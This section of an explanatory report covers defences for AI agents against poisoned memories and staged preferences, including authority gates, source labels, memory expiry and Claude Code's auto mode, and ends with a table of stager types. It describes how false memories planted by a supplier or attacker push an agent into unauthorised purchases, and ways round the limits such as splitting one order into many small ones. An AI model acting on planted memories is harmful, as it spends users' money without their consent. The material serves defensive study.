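### Limiting what an inferred preference can do

Because the agent will sometimes be wrong, designers can also restrict what it does with an unconfirmed preference. Xu and colleagues built a gate that compares the risk of an action with the authority of the memories behind it.

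| Action | Minimum authority required |
|---|---|
| Reading or looking something up | An outside source |
| Navigating a website | The user's own history |
| Making a purchase, changing a password or causing other outside effects | The user's recorded confirmation |

Under these rules, an agent could use a preference inferred from the bin to decide which roast to look up first, but not to place an order. In one set of tests, false memories led to unauthorised actions in 93% of cases without a defence and in none with the gate. Actions the user had confirmed still went ahead. These results depend on correct labels for sources and risks, and the tests left out attackers who trick a real user into confirming. The gate might also do little to stop an agent from choosing an attacker's weather service, since looking up the weather counts as reading.

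A looser rule would let the coffee agent buy one returnable bag of dark roast without asking, but not sign a year's contract. The supplier could then collect many small orders instead, so the limit has to cover the agent's total spending on an unconfirmed preference, not only each purchase.

Microsoft 365 Copilot lets users view saved memories, delete individual ones or turn memory off. Microsoft reports that most AI assistants have settings for viewing memories, but warns that users may not realise anything is wrong or know how to check.

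Deleting one memory may leave others that came from the same source. After Motwani withdrew the documents that contained false items, 67% to 93% of the items the undefended models had saved stayed in memory, because the notes did not record their source. When the notes had source labels, none of the items remained. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate memories were also removed.

A system can also let old inferences expire. In Motwani's tests, untrusted memories lasted 20 sessions unless the user confirmed them. This limited how long a false memory could remain in the system before a suitable request came, but it also removed useful facts. Three models that had never lacked a needed detail without the defence lacked one in 1% to 4% of requests with it. Expiry would protect the coffee agent against bags planted once last spring, but not against a driver who comes every Thursday.

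Coding agents have relied more on limits on actions, and their makers have begun to relax the requirement for human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's default settings required approval for every file change and command. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking.

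In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Claude makes the permission decisions in this mode, and safeguards monitor its actions before they run. Anthropic reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. But safeguards against dangerous commands would probably allow an ordinary coffee order, even if the preference behind it were false.

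### Matching the defence to the stager

Limits on unconfirmed actions reduce the damage from any stager, so the table covers only the other defences.

| Stager | Defences that work | Defences that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier the office can identify | Recording who reaches the bin; asking the staff; random audits with penalties | A label that names only the camera; confirmation from someone who relies on the same bin |
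| An unknown outsider | Asking the staff; random changes to what is available | Penalties |
| One of several users | Asking the other users; linking evidence to the person who produced it; making people live with the choices they display | A lock that all staff can open; asking the stager to confirm |
| Another AI agent | Recording whose preference each message expresses; penalties for an owner the office can identify | Filters for hidden instructions; counting how many agents agree |
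| Several parties working together | Random changes they cannot learn about in time; audits by someone outside the group | Agreement among channels they control |
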